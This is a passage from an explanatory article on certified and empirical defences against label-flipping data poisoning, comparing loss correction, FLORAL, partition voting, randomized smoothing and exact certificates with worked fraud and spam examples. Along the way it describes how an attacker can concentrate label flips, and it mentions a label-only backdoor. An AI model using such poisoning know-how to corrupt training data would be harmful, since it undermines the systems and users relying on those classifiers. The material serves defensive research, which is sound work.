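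- for a legitimate message, bS + (1 − b)T = ℓ₀

Solving these equations gives:

S = ((1 − b)ℓ₁ − aℓ₀) / (1 − a − b)

T = ((1 − a)ℓ₀ − bℓ₁) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a = 0.4 and b = 0, and the filter gives a spam message a score of 0.8. The logarithmic loss is −log 0.8 = 0.223 under the correct label and −log 0.2 = 1.609 under the wrong one. With ordinary training on the noisy labels, the average loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.4 × 1.609 = 0.778. The corrected losses are S = (0.223 − 0.4 × 1.609)/0.6 = −0.701 and T = 1.609. Their average is 0.6 × (−0.701) + 0.4 × 1.609 = 0.223, which equals the loss under the correct label.

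The averages match for any score, so with enough data, training with the corrected loss produces the same filter as training on correct labels. Hanada and Futami's corrected labels, which turned a fraud label of 1 into 1.67, are the same correction in another form.

The correction doesn't restore the information the noise destroyed. It multiplies the difference between the two losses by 1/(1 − a − b), which is ten when labellers get 45% of each class wrong, so each label affects the filter more and the designer needs more labels. The negative loss is also a problem. In the example, S falls without limit as the score approaches 1, so a network that can memorise individual messages can keep lowering its loss by memorising them. Like the noisy-score formula, the correction relies on the model averaging over similar messages.

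It also depends on knowing a and b. If labellers really miss 40% of the spam and the designer assumes some other rate, the filter ends up with the wrong cut-off:

| Miss rate the designer assumes | Score of certain spam | True probability above which the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 40% (correct) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.42 |

A rough estimate is better than none here, but an overestimate makes the filter block mail that is probably legitimate.

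The correction hardly helps against an attacker who concentrates his flips, as in the gift-card region. With a larger attack, the correction would even harm the bank's customers. If the attacker relabels 1,000 of the 10,000 frauds, all in one region, the overall miss rate is 10%, and the correction raises fraud scores everywhere by a ninth. The bank would then automatically block payments outside the region, where the labels are right, if their true fraud probability was above 0.81 instead of 0.9.

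### Training on invented mistakes

Paladini and colleagues protected a fraud detector by training it on artificial frauds. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) proposes FLORAL, a method that trains an SVM on artificial labelling mistakes.

An SVM gives each training example a weight between zero and a fixed maximum. It classifies a new case by a weighted vote of the training labels, in which similar examples count for more. Examples that the SVM fits comfortably get a weight of zero, and examples on the wrong side of the boundary get the maximum. FLORAL assumes that an attacker would flip the labels with the largest weights, and trains in rounds:

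1. Find the training examples with the largest weights.
2. Flip the labels of a random half of them.
3. Adjust all the weights by one step of SVM training on the altered labels.
4. Go back to the original labels and repeat, for 500 to 1,000 rounds.

Bal and colleagues tested this on artificial points arranged in two crescents, on handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, and on IMDB film reviews. For the reviews, the SVM's inputs were 768 numbers per review from RoBERTa, a language model that they had fine-tuned to judge reviews. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test cases at the end of training, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

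| Data and classifier | No false labels | 10% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents, ordinary SVM | 96.8 | 90.0 | 71.7 | – |
| Crescents, FLORAL | 96.6 | 90.7 | 76.8 | – |
| Digits, ordinary SVM | 99.2 | 92.0 | 74.1 | – |
| Digits, FLORAL | 99.1 | 97.8 | 83.0 | – |
| Reviews, RoBERTa alone | 91.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 77.2 |
| Reviews, ordinary SVM | 91.1 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| Reviews, FLORAL | 91.1 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 86.4 |

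FLORAL loses almost no accuracy when the labels are clean, and it helped a good deal on the digits. On the reviews, with 40% of the labels false, it scores less than one point above an ordinary SVM given the same inputs. Bal and colleagues emphasise its nine-point advantage over RoBERTa, but the ordinary SVM has nearly all of that advantage too. Some of the advantage may also come from clean labels, because it isn't clear whether the network that produced the SVMs' inputs had been fine-tuned on the clean labels or the false ones.

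The digits result also needs a caveat, because the attacker chose labels by the same rule that FLORAL trains against. When the attacker instead used one of the attacks from Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, FLORAL's lead at 10% false labels shrank from 5.8 points to 1.2, although at 25% it was still 7.5.

When the training labels are already poisoned, some of FLORAL's flips correct false labels. On the crescents, it corrected 25% to 35% of them, probably because an SVM gives the maximum weight to a false label it doesn't fit, which makes FLORAL likely to pick that label. In the gift-card region, the SVM would fit the 180 false labels, and the 20 correct ones would have the largest weights. FLORAL would then tend to flip the correct labels, much as the label checks deleted them.

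A designer also has to decide how many labels to flip in each round. On the crescents, the best number was low with clean labels and higher with heavily poisoned ones, and Bal and colleagues report the best setting for each case. A designer who doesn't know how many labels are poisoned can't choose the setting this way. Training takes about as much computation as training an ordinary SVM the same way, but each step compares every training example with every other, which means 400 million pairs for the 20,000 reviews.

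### Splitting the data and taking a vote

FLORAL comes with no proof that a cleverer attack would fail. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give such a proof for a method that splits the training data into parts, as Scholten and Günnemann later did for prediction sets. A separate model trains on each part, and the models vote on each new case, so a false label can change at most one vote.

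Suppose 1,001 models vote 700 to 301 that a message is spam. Each flipped label can switch at most one vote to the losing side, which narrows the gap of 399 by two. After 199 flips the vote is still at least 501 to 500, so reversing the result takes at least 200. If the training data was already poisoned, models trained on the clean labels would have reached the same result, as long as the attacker flipped no more than 199 labels.

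The split must not depend on the labels. If it did, flipping a label could move the example to a different part, changing two models, and the guarantee would drop from 199 flips to 99. Levine and Feizi sort the training images by their pixel values and assign them to the parts in turn. This is safe only if the attacker can't add images, since one extra image would shift every later image to a different part. When the attacker can add images, Levine and Feizi instead use the sum of each image's pixel values to choose its part. They also fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.

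If the attacker can change only labels, the images themselves are trustworthy, and every model can use all of them. Levine and Feizi first train a network on the images without labels to extract useful features, then train each voter on those features and the labels in its own part. They measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote both classifies correctly and guarantees against a given number of flips. The table shows how many flips it takes to bring certified accuracy down to 50%. The total times come from multiplying the reported time per model by the number of models, on one graphics processor, and leave out the initial feature training:

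| Data | Models | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy of one model (%) | Flips at 50% certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 25 | 47 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 392 | 5.5 hours |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.6 | 80.8 | 485 | 3 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.9 | 57.7 | 645 | 8 hours |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 95.8 | 83.6 | 176 | 5.2 hours |

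With 1,000 models, the classifier labels 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only half of all the images are guaranteed to stay correctly classified if up to 392 training labels, or 0.8%, are flipped. Using more models allows a larger guarantee, because the number of flips it covers can't exceed half the number of models. But each model then has fewer labels to learn from and is less accurate. Training the models in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

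Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get larger guarantees by using each example to train several models, following a fixed pattern.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers inputs with a backdoor trigger, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. But the label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam reproduced flipped 1,500 labels, and a vote among 1,000 models can be guaranteed to withstand at most 500 flips. The guarantee therefore wouldn't cover that attack, though the vote might still withstand it.

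A certified prediction can also be wrong. On MNIST's 1s and 7s, Levine and Feizi grouped the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using the labels, then named each cluster by a majority vote of its labels. The resulting classifier was right on 95.5% of test images, and flipping 5,952 training labels, nearly 46% of them, could not have changed any of its predictions. The other 4.5% of test images fall in the wrong cluster, and the same certificate guarantees that the classifier would still get them wrong after that many flips.

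### Adding random flips on purpose

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses random label flips to defend against flips chosen by an attacker. In principle, the designer makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with probability q, trains a classifier on every copy and takes a vote. The random flips partly mask the attacker's. With q = 0.4, a label keeps its original value in about 60% of the copies, and if the attacker flips it first, the original value still appears in about 40%.

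If a share p of the classifiers vote for the winning class, and there are two classes, the result can't change as long as the number of flips r satisfies:

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q))

When 99% of the votes are on one side, the guarantee covers 19 flipped labels at q = 0.4 and none at q = 0.1. Covering 100 flips at q = 0.4 requires the losing side to have only about one vote in 44 million, a share far too small to measure by training classifiers and counting their votes.

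Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore avoid the sampling. They use least-squares linear classifiers, whose output for a new case is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the effect of random flips with a formula. The extra work grows only in proportion to the number of training examples, so this takes much less computation than training 1,000 networks. For difficult images, the linear classifier can use features from a network trained without the labels.

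More noise gives larger guarantees for the same vote but makes the classifier less accurate. When Bal and colleagues ran this method on clean MNIST 1s and 7s, its ordinary accuracy was 97.3% with q = 0.1, 92.1% with q = 0.3 and 83.6% with q = 0.4. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves report 94.5% on that task, compared with 99.1% without the defence. Levine and Feizi report that certified accuracy on the same task was below 70% at 2,000 flips. On photographs of dogs and fish, the method kept 81.3% certified accuracy at an attack size that could have reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to less than 1%.

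Partition voting did better on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, it had 50% certified accuracy at 392 label flips, compared with 175 for smoothing. On MNIST with all ten digits, smoothing couldn't certify most images against 200 flips, and its ordinary accuracy was below 60%.

### Counting the flips exactly

Both certificates are conservative, so a prediction may withstand more label flips than they guarantee. An exact certificate would give the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction.

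Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, look for a number of this kind. They ask how few labels an attacker must change before some linear rule can fit all the labels and also give a chosen test case the class he wants. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so exact answers are practical only for small training sets, which a solver can handle with one yes-or-no variable per label. For larger sets they calculate two bounds:

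- For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly and add the results. A rule for the whole set can't make fewer errors in a part than the best rule for that part alone.
- For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test case with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count the original labels that it gets wrong.

Computing the lower bound took under four minutes per test case on average, and computing the upper bound took under two. At four minutes each, the lower bounds for the 8,905 test cases in the census data would take about 25 days on one machine.

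The bounds are often far apart. For handwritten 0s and 4s, with 1,404 training examples, the upper bound averaged 11 flips and the lower bound averaged 0.03. Changing two labels was enough to let a linear rule classify one particular 0 as a 4. For the census data, with 80,136 examples, the upper bound averaged 2,542 flips and the lower bound averaged 87, but the lower bound was zero for most test cases and so guaranteed nothing for them.

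Even a high lower bound doesn't protect an ordinary SVM, because an SVM needn't fit all its training labels. In the earlier example of ten points on a line, suppose an attacker wants the classifier to call a new case at 8.5 negative. By Gupta and colleagues' definition he needs three flips, at points 6, 7 and 8, but two were enough for the linear SVM, which called everything negative after only 9 and 10 were flipped. Their experiments show the same gap. For short film reviews, their average upper bound was 1,758 flips, while an older method that uses knowledge of how the victim trains found attacks averaging 67 flips, which produced the wanted class 61% of the time. Their bounds therefore measure how well the labels determine a linear rule, and they don't translate into a certified accuracy.

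*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) extends exact certificates to neural networks. A very wide network, trained in a suitable way, behaves much like an SVM with a particular kernel, so a solver can search over the label flips and the resulting classifier together. The answer is exact for this idealised network but only approximate for a real network of limited width. The search can take exponentially long, so it suits tasks with few labelled examples.

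### How much poison is too much?

Partition voting tolerates more poisoned examples when each model can learn from fewer examples. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to do a task accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, to within a constant factor, whatever the defence. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, but if it is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

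The CIFAR-10 results fit this idea. When Levine and Feizi trained 50 networks from scratch on about 1,000 images each, the vote was right 70.2% of the time, and certified accuracy fell to 50% against an attacker who could add or remove nine images. When the models used features learned from unlabelled images, 50 labels per model were enough for 89.0% accuracy, and certified accuracy fell to 50% only at 392 flipped labels. Part of the gain comes from assuming a weaker attacker, who can't change the images. Still, the results suggest that a designer can get more protection by finding better features than by splitting the same data into more parts.

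For a rare class, the relevant N is the number of examples of that class. A vote can still be accurate when this number is small. In the traffic-sign experiment, each of the 400 models had only about two labels per type of sign, and the vote was right 95.8% of the time. A bank without such good features would do worse. If it splits its data into 1,001 parts, its 200 gift-card frauds can reach at most 200 of them. The other 801 models are trained without any examples of this fraud, and if they classify such payments as legitimate, the bank misses these frauds even without an attack. The certificate for this 801-to-200 vote then guarantees that the wrong answer will stay the same under any 300 label flips.

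If the training data were split into 21 parts, each model would train on nine or ten of the frauds and might learn to recognise them. But the certificate could then cover at most ten flipped labels, and the attacker flipped 180.
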